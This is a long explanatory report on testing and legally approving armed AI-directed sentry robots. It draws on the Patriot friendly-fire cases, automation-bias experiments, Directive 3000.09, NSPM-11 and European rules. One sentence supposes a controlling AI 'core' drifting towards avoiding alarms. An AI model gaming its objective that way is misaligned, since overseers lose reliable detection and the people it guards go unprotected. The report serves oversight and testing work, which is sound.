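Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The British case is better documented because of the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. This crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system also sent an electronic "friend or foe" query (IFF), and the aircraft didn't reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, in accordance with their rules,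 and killed both men on board.

A person therefore took part in the decision and had more time than the supervisor has in the 12-alarm example. But the crew had almost nothing to check the computer against. The missing reply seemed to confirm that the target was a missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would not have replied either. The core could make the same mistake at the guard site if it counted a missing signal from a cleaner's badge as evidence that she was hostile.

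The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, so the crew's decision not to wait is easier to understand than the arrangements that left them to make it. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told parliament that several factors contributed and that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

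The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined three incidents. In the second shooting, the Patriot missile system misidentified an American aircraft as a ballistic missile. The full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't describe what the Patriot crew saw. In the third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, which then bombed a radar.

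The British findings and the American committee's conclusions separate into four kinds of cause:

| Cause | What the inquiries found | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them | Software and displays that give operators more control |
| Procedure | The rules allowed the crew to fire on that classification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, and planners had not allowed for Patriot positions when they set the return route | Closer coordination of airspace, an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off, and safe corridors for returning aircraft |
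| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. They practised on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms | Training to match the greater control by operators |
| Equipment | The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Repairs to the IFF, a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, and better sharing of data between units |

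Patriot did its main job well, with the Defense Science Board counting eight successes and one probable success against nine ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The lesson for the guard site is that a human decision can add very little protection. The accidents don't show how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of false alarms that Patriot crews correctly refused.

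### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can make people act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They usually then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes for the better and for the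 worse, so they measure reliance rather than error. Skill at the task also seems to matter, as people who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

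Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the other group and had much higher practice scores (77% correct against 52%), although the analysis adjusted for those scores. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that result is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number they report is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. Some of the people counted as rejecting the advice had probably agreed with it from the start.

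Other experiments found much larger effects. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. When a robot disagreed with them, which it did at random, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. The task was not meant to resemble real military procedure. People who had first chosen "civilian" were less willing to change their minds, which is mildly reassuring.

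Professional experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but may not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

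*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong guidance had a modest effect. The study asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and half the guidance was wrong. People gave the wrong answer for 43% of the faces with wrong guidance, compared with about 33% in an earlier group without guidance. Whether the guidance supposedly came from an AI or from people made no significant difference. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also found a fairly small effect in radiography, where wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

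This spread may be partly due to differences in what participants could check for themselves. Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory, while Pearson's could keep looking at the face. A supervisor with a dark, blurred picture is more like Holbrook's participants, and one with clear live video is more like Pearson's.

The results also depend on who is tested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because paid online volunteers have little reason to check the advice. The radiologists are an exception, so an owner shouldn't assume that professionals are immune.

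Asking supervisors whether they trust the core is a poor substitute for testing them, because their answers may not match their behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often said they distrusted a robot's moral advice, and none reported following it blindly, but Holbrook's participants might have said the same.

### Why a better core can make the supervisor worse

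Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Making the guard site's core more accurate could therefore reduce wrong approvals by much less than it reduces false alarms. With 15 false alarms a month and a supervisor who wrongly approves 1 in 100, the site has 0.15 wrong approvals a month. If engineers make the core 100 times better, it raises only 0.15 false alarms a month, but most alarms are now real and the supervisor gets used to approving them. If the supervisor then approves half of the remaining false alarms, the site has 0.075 wrong approvals a month, half as many as before.

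With the original core, the supervisor is more likely to make the opposite mistake. Only about 6% of that core's alarms are real, so the supervisor may learn to refuse everything, including the one real intruder each month. Testers therefore have to repeat the supervisor test whenever the core's error rate changes substantially, even if the screen and the staff stay the same.

### A test on ordinary shifts

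Testers can stage an intrusion at an unannounced time during a normal shift. They can't wait for enough real ones, because at the invented site an intruder comes in only about 1 of every 90 eight-hour shifts. An hour-long test in a quiet office, with an alarm every minute, would reveal little about how a supervisor performs at 5 a.m. For the staged intrusion, testers replace the weapons with recorders, obtain the supervisors' consent beforehand, and have a second guard post watch for real intruders.

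A plan might use 400 shifts. A quarter would contain no staged event, so that supervisors couldn't count on one, and the rest would contain one each:

| Staged event | Shifts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The core recommends force against a harmless volunteer | 150 | Wrong approvals |
| The core correctly reports an intruder | 50 | Wrong refusals and time to decide |
| The core labels a visible intruder harmless | 50 | Threats the supervisor misses without an alarm |
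| The core or several robots lose contact | 50 | Time to stop and recovery |

The third kind of event fills a gap in the aircraft experiments, which didn't test whether people notice what the machine has missed.

Half of the staged events should come in the last two hours of a night shift, after several nights in a row. Testers should report the results of these events separately so that the overall average doesn't hide mistakes by tired supervisors. Staging three events every four shifts will keep supervisors more alert than they would normally be. To measure this effect, testers can leave some supervisors without any event for 20 shifts, then compare how they and the other supervisors handle the next one.

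To test for lost communication, testers can freeze the picture from a robot and time how long the supervisor takes to notice. They can also cut the link just before a stop command, or just after an approval to check that the approval lapses. "Time to stop" should run from the start of the fault until the last robot stops, and the slowest results matter more than the average. Recovery begins when contact returns and ends when the supervisor can correctly state where every robot is, which alarms are open and which approvals still hold. Richard and colleagues report that more automation usually improves routine performance but makes recovery worse, so testers need to measure recovery even when results on quiet shifts are good.

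Testers should divide wrong approvals by the number of harmless people against whom the core recommended force. Dividing by all recommendations would make the supervisor look better whenever the core was right. For medicine, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The same records would show testers how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, which is the measure of automation bias that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes. But asking supervisors for a first judgement makes them look more carefully, so testers should ask for one in only half of the events and use the normal procedure in the rest.

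Even if supervisors refused all 150 wrongful recommendations, testers could rule out only error rates above about 2%. To support the assumed rate of 1 in 100, testers would need supervisors to refuse 299 wrongful recommendations without an error, and more if a few supervisors make most of the mistakes.

After deployment, the owner should keep recording how often the supervisor refuses approval and why. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. At a site where 94% of alarms are false, a supervisor who approves nearly everything is clearly not checking.

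Training may help supervisors who fail the test. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But the participants were classifying images of tissue, and a warning given to a supervisor on the first day may have little effect after a year without incidents. Regular practice with false advice, which the Patriot crews lacked, seems better, and testers can check whether it works by repeating the test.

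### Does human approval make defence too slow?

Some military planners argue that a force that keeps a person in the decision loop will lose to an enemy that doesn't. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026 quotes the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

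When a missile is incoming, a person who has half a second to veto a shot adds very little, and waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic system, and it expected future conflicts to be more demanding than Iraq. It still recommended more operator control, because Patriot also had to operate among thousands of friendly aircraft.

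Whether approval is too slow therefore depends on the target and the time available. Suppose a robot at the guard site detects somebody 80 metres from the fence, and each check still takes 10 seconds:

| Approach | Time to reach the fence | Complete checks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.4 metres per second | 57 seconds | 5 |
| Running, 6 metres per second | 13 seconds | 1 |
| Car, 20 metres per second | 4 seconds | None |

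Approval is fast enough for one person on foot, though only just if they are running, and too slow for several runners or a car. Changes to the site can give the supervisor more time. A second fence that takes a minute to climb allows time for six more checks, and a camera 400 metres down the road would detect the car 20 seconds before it arrived. A steel barrier can stop the car, so nobody has to decide in four seconds whether the driver is an attacker or a courier whose brakes have failed.

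## The approvals required before deployment

Even with good test results, the robots need approval before anyone switches them on. Who must approve them depends on who owns them, whether they are armed and what they may shoot at. In the first case, the invented site is an American military compound and its twelve robots carry guns.

### Which edition of the directive is in force

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which relays a report by The Washington Post, says no new edition had appeared by the end of September. As of early December 2026, no text of an update has been made public, so it is not publicly known what will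 change. The rules described here come from the edition dated 25 January 2023, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Anyone preparing an assurance case should first check which edition is in force, because a new definition could move a system from one approval route to another.

### Which sentry robots need senior review

The directive sends some armed systems to three senior officials and leaves the rest to the ordinary process for buying weapons. For a sentry robot, the route depends mostly on who selects the target and whether the target is a person:

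| Arrangement at the site | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The core points out a person, and the supervisor selects that person before any shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same, but the robots also have a mode in which they select people themselves | Autonomous | Yes |
| The robots select and shoot down attacking drones while the supervisor can override them | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
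| The robots select and shoot at people while the supervisor can override them | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The supervisor permits force against anyone who crosses the fence tonight | Probably autonomous | Yes |

Drone defence doesn't need senior review because of an exemption for local defence. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect an installation with people in it from attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. It includes networked defence, so the weapon doesn't have to be at the installation, and a core that directs guns around a base fits well. It applies only to "materiel targets", equipment such as drones and missiles. The 2012 edition expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. A robot that selects and fires at people therefore needs senior review even if a supervisor is watching and can stop it.

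A car speeding towards the gate is harder to classify. The car is equipment, but it has a driver, who may be a courier whose brakes have failed. The directive doesn't settle whether the exemption covers this case. It does set up a working group that advises on whether a system needs senior review, and a careful owner would consult that group before relying on the exemption.

Permission to shoot anyone who crosses the fence also fails, but for a different reason. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of targets, and "anyone inside the fence" looks much more like a class. If Samsung's engineers did program the SGR-A1 to treat every human in the Demilitarized Zone as an enemy, a version that fired by itself would have needed senior review under these rules.

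At the invented site, the supervisor approves force against each person, so the owner could call the robots semi-autonomous and skip the three officials' approval. The definition of semi-autonomous allows the core to find, track, identify and prioritise people, and to time the shot, as long as the operator controls the selection of each target. It doesn't require the operator to select carefully, so a supervisor who approves everything would still meet it. The directive has separate requirements for training and screen design that address this problem, but they don't affect whether the three officials must approve the system.

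The wording leaves another gap, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from review if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. The Super aEgis II, with its three modes, would clearly need review. It is less clear whether a robot needs review if changing a setting would let it run autonomously but its owner sincerely intends never to change it. The Pentagon's purchasing rules have to require a written record of why a system is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. The site's assessor should read that record alongside the results of the supervisor tests.

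An owner might also buy the core separately, as command software, and attach it to robots that are already approved as semi-autonomous weapons. Each purchase looks harmless, and nobody reviews the combination. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets, including software that commands the machines that fire. That seems right for a centrally controlled sentry system, because the core makes the most important judgement. The present wording can be read the same way, but a purchasing office could easily miss this.

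Exempt systems still have to pass tests and a legal review. Commanders also may not use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover. If the site's turrets were supplied for drone defence, using them against intruders would need a new approval.

### What the officials verify

Robots that need senior review go through it twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the system. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The early review examines the design and the plans for testing it. The later one examines what the tests found. At the invented site, the evidence for the second review might look like this:

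| What the officials verify before fielding | Evidence the site could offer |
|---|---|
| Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals in the staged events on ordinary shifts |
| The system works under realistic conditions, including against an adversary | Recognition results for each condition, and attempts by a separate team to deceive the core |
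| Safety and security measures are in place, and somebody monitors for changes | Fault tree, interlock tests and records of where people walk |
| Engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | A timed correction of a known fault, with the repeated tests |
| Trained operators can understand the screen and switch functions off | Time to stop, measured with the core working and with it faulty |
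| Training and doctrine explain the system's limits | Practice with false advice from the core |
| The use of AI follows the department's ethical principles | Records of training data, and error rates for different groups of visitors |
| Lawyers have completed their review | A written legal opinion on the intended use |

Testing must also include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". For an agentic core, this means looking for goals or failures that appear only when its parts work together. The directive doesn't explain how to do this, and the established methods are weak.

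The directive also sets no numerical limit on failures, so the officials could approve the site's robots at one wrongful use of force in 100 years or one in 10. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This expressly doesn't mean getting the lowest possible risk by never engaging anyone. That qualification is sensible, since there is little reason to arm a robot that never fires, but it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

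The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who decides where to place a weapon, when to activate it and what it may attack may already have exercised the judgment that officials consider appropriate. The directive also sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

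Prototypes also need the second review, because "fielding" covers any operational use. Twelve experimental robots that guard a real compound therefore count as fielded. In cases of urgent military need, the senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. As written, the waiver covers only the senior review, and other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review.

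Outsiders can't check how strictly officials apply these requirements. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported little change three years later. So there is no public example of a successful file for a sentry robot, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever refused one. Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive reflects serious work on policy and process but calls it an inadequate answer to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive is also internal policy, which military staff must follow but the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

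### What NSPM-11 means by assurance

The presidential memorandum applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, armed or not, so it would cover the core even if the robots carried only cameras. It requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines all four terms:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. For the core, those are the stated operating conditions.
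- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. If the owner excluded snow from the tests, someone still has to find out what the robots do when it snows.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A core that has drifted towards avoiding alarms has a problem here, even if no robot has broken a rule.
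- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. The definition doesn't require the correction to come before the shot.

None of the four has a threshold or a test. The White House gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard testing methods. Two White House officials will review the methods, which may be published only "where appropriate", so an outside assessor may never see them.

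The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would give the site some protection against an unexpected update like CrowdStrike's. But if the maker of the core discovers that the latest version mistakes umbrellas for rifles, it may be unable to stop the robots itself and will have to reach someone in the government who can. The contract should name that person and set a time limit.

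Two other documents affect the file less directly. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 guides how commanders plan attacks and doesn't approve any weapon. It anticipates that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. But before fielding a weapon, the officials must verify that doctrine leaves room for human judgment, and doctrine written around fully autonomous weapons would make that check harder to pass. The second document is a software instruction in effect since 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. If a language model wrote part of an interlock, the file should record which model wrote it and who checked it.

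### The shortcut for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main terms. If one part of the department has cleared a component, configuration or test result, other parts facing the same threat must use the existing documentation. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, approvers issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

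The memo covers only drone defence, so it doesn't shorten the approval of a robot that shoots at people. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and permits no compromise on public safety. The memo still matters to the invented site because turrets like the Bullfrog could be brought there as drone defence.

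Reusing test results is reasonable when the conditions match. If a turret has hit 299 drones in a row on a desert range, that supports a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 drones there, and repeating the trial on another desert range would waste months. But those hits don't show where the bullets would land at a compound with 500 visitors a day. The memo limits reuse to the same use case, which should prevent the desert results from being reused at the compound, but only if somebody describes the use case in enough detail to include the people behind the drone.

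Ten days is enough to read a complete file but not to run a missing trial, so much depends on whether the lawyers feel free to say they haven't yet received the information they need. Interim approval could be safer than it sounds if its conditions actually limit the exposure, for instance by allowing the turrets to fire only when the yard is empty.

The memo's incentives are more worrying. A refusal requires a signed explanation to the department's counter-drone task force, and if an approver hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Neither account mentions a similar report for an approval. Officials, like the supervisor, will probably approve more readily if they have to justify only refusals.

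Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removes references to a particular deputy general counsel, including a line that would have had that lawyer help coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. Officials must also record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent reports no change to the 10-day target or to the reuse of tests. The reason for the correction is unknown because the Pentagon didn't immediately answer her questions.

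### Should approval be faster?

When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he argued that war now changes faster than the process that supplies it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same article attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. The command is supposed to begin work by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. CSIS adds that caution has a downside, because Russia learns from every autonomous system it fields while the United States deliberates. But CSIS wants the American military to learn in training areas and exercises, with systematic evaluation, which is compatible with a strict review before anyone uses the system on real visitors.

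Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 that a rushed update to the directive risked friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that an adversary could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hurting local people so that the host country expels American forces. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum supports constitutional rights in words only. Horowitz, who is less worried, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want weapons that work, though he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions on force into law.

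Specifying the threat resolves much of this dispute. Armed drones over a base may kill people this month, so a gun that shoots them down has obvious value. Speed is worth much less at the invented compound, where one intruder comes every 30 days and guards already deal with him. If a proper test delays the armed robots by six months, the guards handle about six more intruders the way they do now. If the owner skips the test and the core turns out to make ten times as many errors as claimed, the expected number of wrongful shootings rises tenfold until someone notices.

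The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require appropriate human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but doesn't define that judgment, according to NOTUS. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing and reporting duties into law. It would create a command for robotic systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That command would be testing robots it exists to field quickly, which is a reason to want a second, independent tester. As of 17 November, the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212, and the Senate had not taken up its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

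### British policy and the legal review of weapons

Britain has no equivalent of the three American officials. Its main rule for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all of the ministry's AI, not only weapons, so unlike Directive 3000.09 it would apply to an unarmed sentry's core. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical as well as technical risks, and more senior people scrutinise the more serious ones. British defence standards separately require a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, government policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

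The bigger difference between Britain and the United States is in treaty law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, so it must carry out these reviews. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

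Lawyers can largely judge from a rifle's design whether it is lawful, but whether the robots at the invented site can lawfully use it depends on how the core behaves, so the lawyers also need the test results. If the tests include no surrenders, or the core handles half of them wrongly, no lawyer can reasonably conclude that it will comply with the ban on attacking people who surrender. The lawyers should therefore help choose the test cases, not just receive a report at the end.

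In peacetime, the laws of war mostly don't apply at the compound, and the stricter rules for policing do. Under those rules, guards may generally use lethal force only when it is necessary to protect life. A man who has climbed the fence to steal copper does not threaten anyone's life. A weapon can therefore pass a review for use in war and still be unlawful to use at the compound in peacetime.

Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, no international body checks them, and relatively few countries are known to carry them out systematically. The article also sets no standard of proof, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same error rate.

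### Talks on a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. More than 120 states favour a binding agreement, including Austria, Mexico, Brazil and Pakistan. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted one, mostly arguing that existing law is enough or that a treaty would be premature. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

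In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and regulating the rest. This would affect sentry robots more than almost any other weapon. A robot could still defend a base against drones, but it would not be allowed to select people and shoot at them, however thoroughly it had been tested.

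In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours on the last day of talks in Geneva weakening the draft, according to RTVI's account of a Washington Post report. They removed requirements that systems be predictable and reliable, that ethics be taken into account, and that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. The Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the closed meeting, and neither government answered its questions, so the details are uncertain. The draft was only advisory. The deleted provisions resemble duties in the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States may object more to international commitments than to the practices themselves.

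The convention's review conference was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and decide whether to give the process a formal mandate to produce an agreement. No reliable account of the outcome could be found, so the states' positions described above date from before the conference. Even a successful conference would normally have led to negotiations rather than a treaty, and any treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

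### An unarmed guard robot in the European Union

If the hypothetical site is a warehouse in the Netherlands and its twelve robots carry cameras, lights and loudspeakers, no general or minister has to approve them. The manufacturer assesses the product, draws up a technical file, declares that it meets the law and attaches the CE mark. For some products, an independent body must also be involved.

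From 20 January 2027, the main law on the physical machine is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery. If such a machine needs supervision, the supervisor must be able to receive information from it remotely and to stop it or move it to a safe position. If a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, the maker needs an outside body to assess it. At the warehouse, this would apply to a learned program that keeps the robot from hitting a cleaner. It wouldn't necessarily apply to the program that decides whether she is an intruder, unless somebody relies on that decision for safety. Putting collision avoidance in a simple, separate interlock may therefore make the robot easier to approve as well as safer.

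The AI Act covers more of what the core does. How strictly depends on what the core infers from people's bodies:

- A core that only detects "a person" at the fence probably has few duties.
- A core that compares faces at a distance with a list of known people performs remote biometric identification, which counts as high-risk. The maker then needs risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy.
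- A core that infers hostile intentions from a face or a way of walking may count as an emotion-recognition system, since the Act's definition includes intentions. That is high-risk too, and with employees it could run into the ban on inferring emotions at work.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but in 2026 lawmakers postponed its high-risk duties. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. A robot could therefore be sold in early 2027 before anyone has to show that its face recognition is accurate, but a careful buyer should ask for that evidence anyway.

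The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed and built for military or police purposes. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, but it does cover the police. So a robot specially designed for the police is exempt from the machinery rules, but its AI is still regulated. An ordinary guard robot that an army borrows for a barracks may fall outside the AI Act while it is used there, although the Act still covers an identical robot at the warehouse next door.

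### Robot safety standards

Manufacturers usually show that a machine is safe by following published standards. These are voluntary, but in Europe a machine that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. No widely used standard is specific to guard robots, so manufacturers combine several. ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce the risks of a machine. ISO 13849 covers the reliability of safety-related controls, such as a stop button. ISO 13482 was written for personal care robots that work close to people, and it suits guard robots better than the standards for factory arms do. In North America, UL 3300 covers service robots in homes and businesses.

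Such standards address real dangers of guard robots. In 2016 a security robot made by the American company Knightscope collided with a toddler at a Californian shopping centre. Tests of speed, braking, stability and obstacle detection address that kind of accident. A robot could pass all of them and still report every visitor in a hooded raincoat as an intruder, because none of these standards tests how well it identifies intruders. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 also expressly excludes military robots and those used by public forces, so certification under it would provide little assurance about an armed version built on the same chassis.

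The United States has no general federal licence for commercial guard robots. The main constraints are workplace safety law, state rules on private security and the threat of lawsuits. The most relevant precedent for an armed private robot is *Katko v. Briney* (1971), in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door. The shotgun injured a trespasser who had come to steal old bottles. The court held that owners may not use a device to inflict deadly force where they could not lawfully use that force in person. This rule would apply even if the central AI identified trespassers correctly, because the man shot in *Katko* was in fact trespassing.

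### American police and border agencies

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Department of Defense. A city police department could buy the same armed robot without approval from any of the three officials. The Constitution still applies to the police, and the Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that they may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a serious threat. That ruling limits when an officer may use a robot to kill, but it doesn't require anyone to test the robot first.

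In 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The robot carried an explosive to him. A person made every decision, so the case concerns the use of armed robots, not autonomy.

The clearest limits are local. California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires police to get an elected body's approval, at a public meeting, for their policy on military equipment, including remotely piloted ground robots. San Francisco's supervisors used this process in November 2022, when they voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. Oakland's police had dropped a similar idea shortly before. The law makes the debate public, unlike the secret federal reviews, but councillors are poorly placed to judge an error rate. They could require an independent test report before they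 vote. AB 481 also doesn't bind federal agencies or private guards, and most states have no similar law.

US Customs and Border Protection, which has worked on legged sentry robots, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the Pentagon's directive doesn't cover it. The directive would apply if soldiers ran armed robots at the border, but not if the robots carried only sensors. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, but agencies can grant themselves waivers and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. NSPM-11 may apply to some of those systems, since it covers any agency with a national security role. A president can replace any of these executive policies, which is why the Federation of American Scientists wanted binding rules before the robots leave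 the test site.

### Who approves, on what evidence

| System | Who approves it | Evidence required | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
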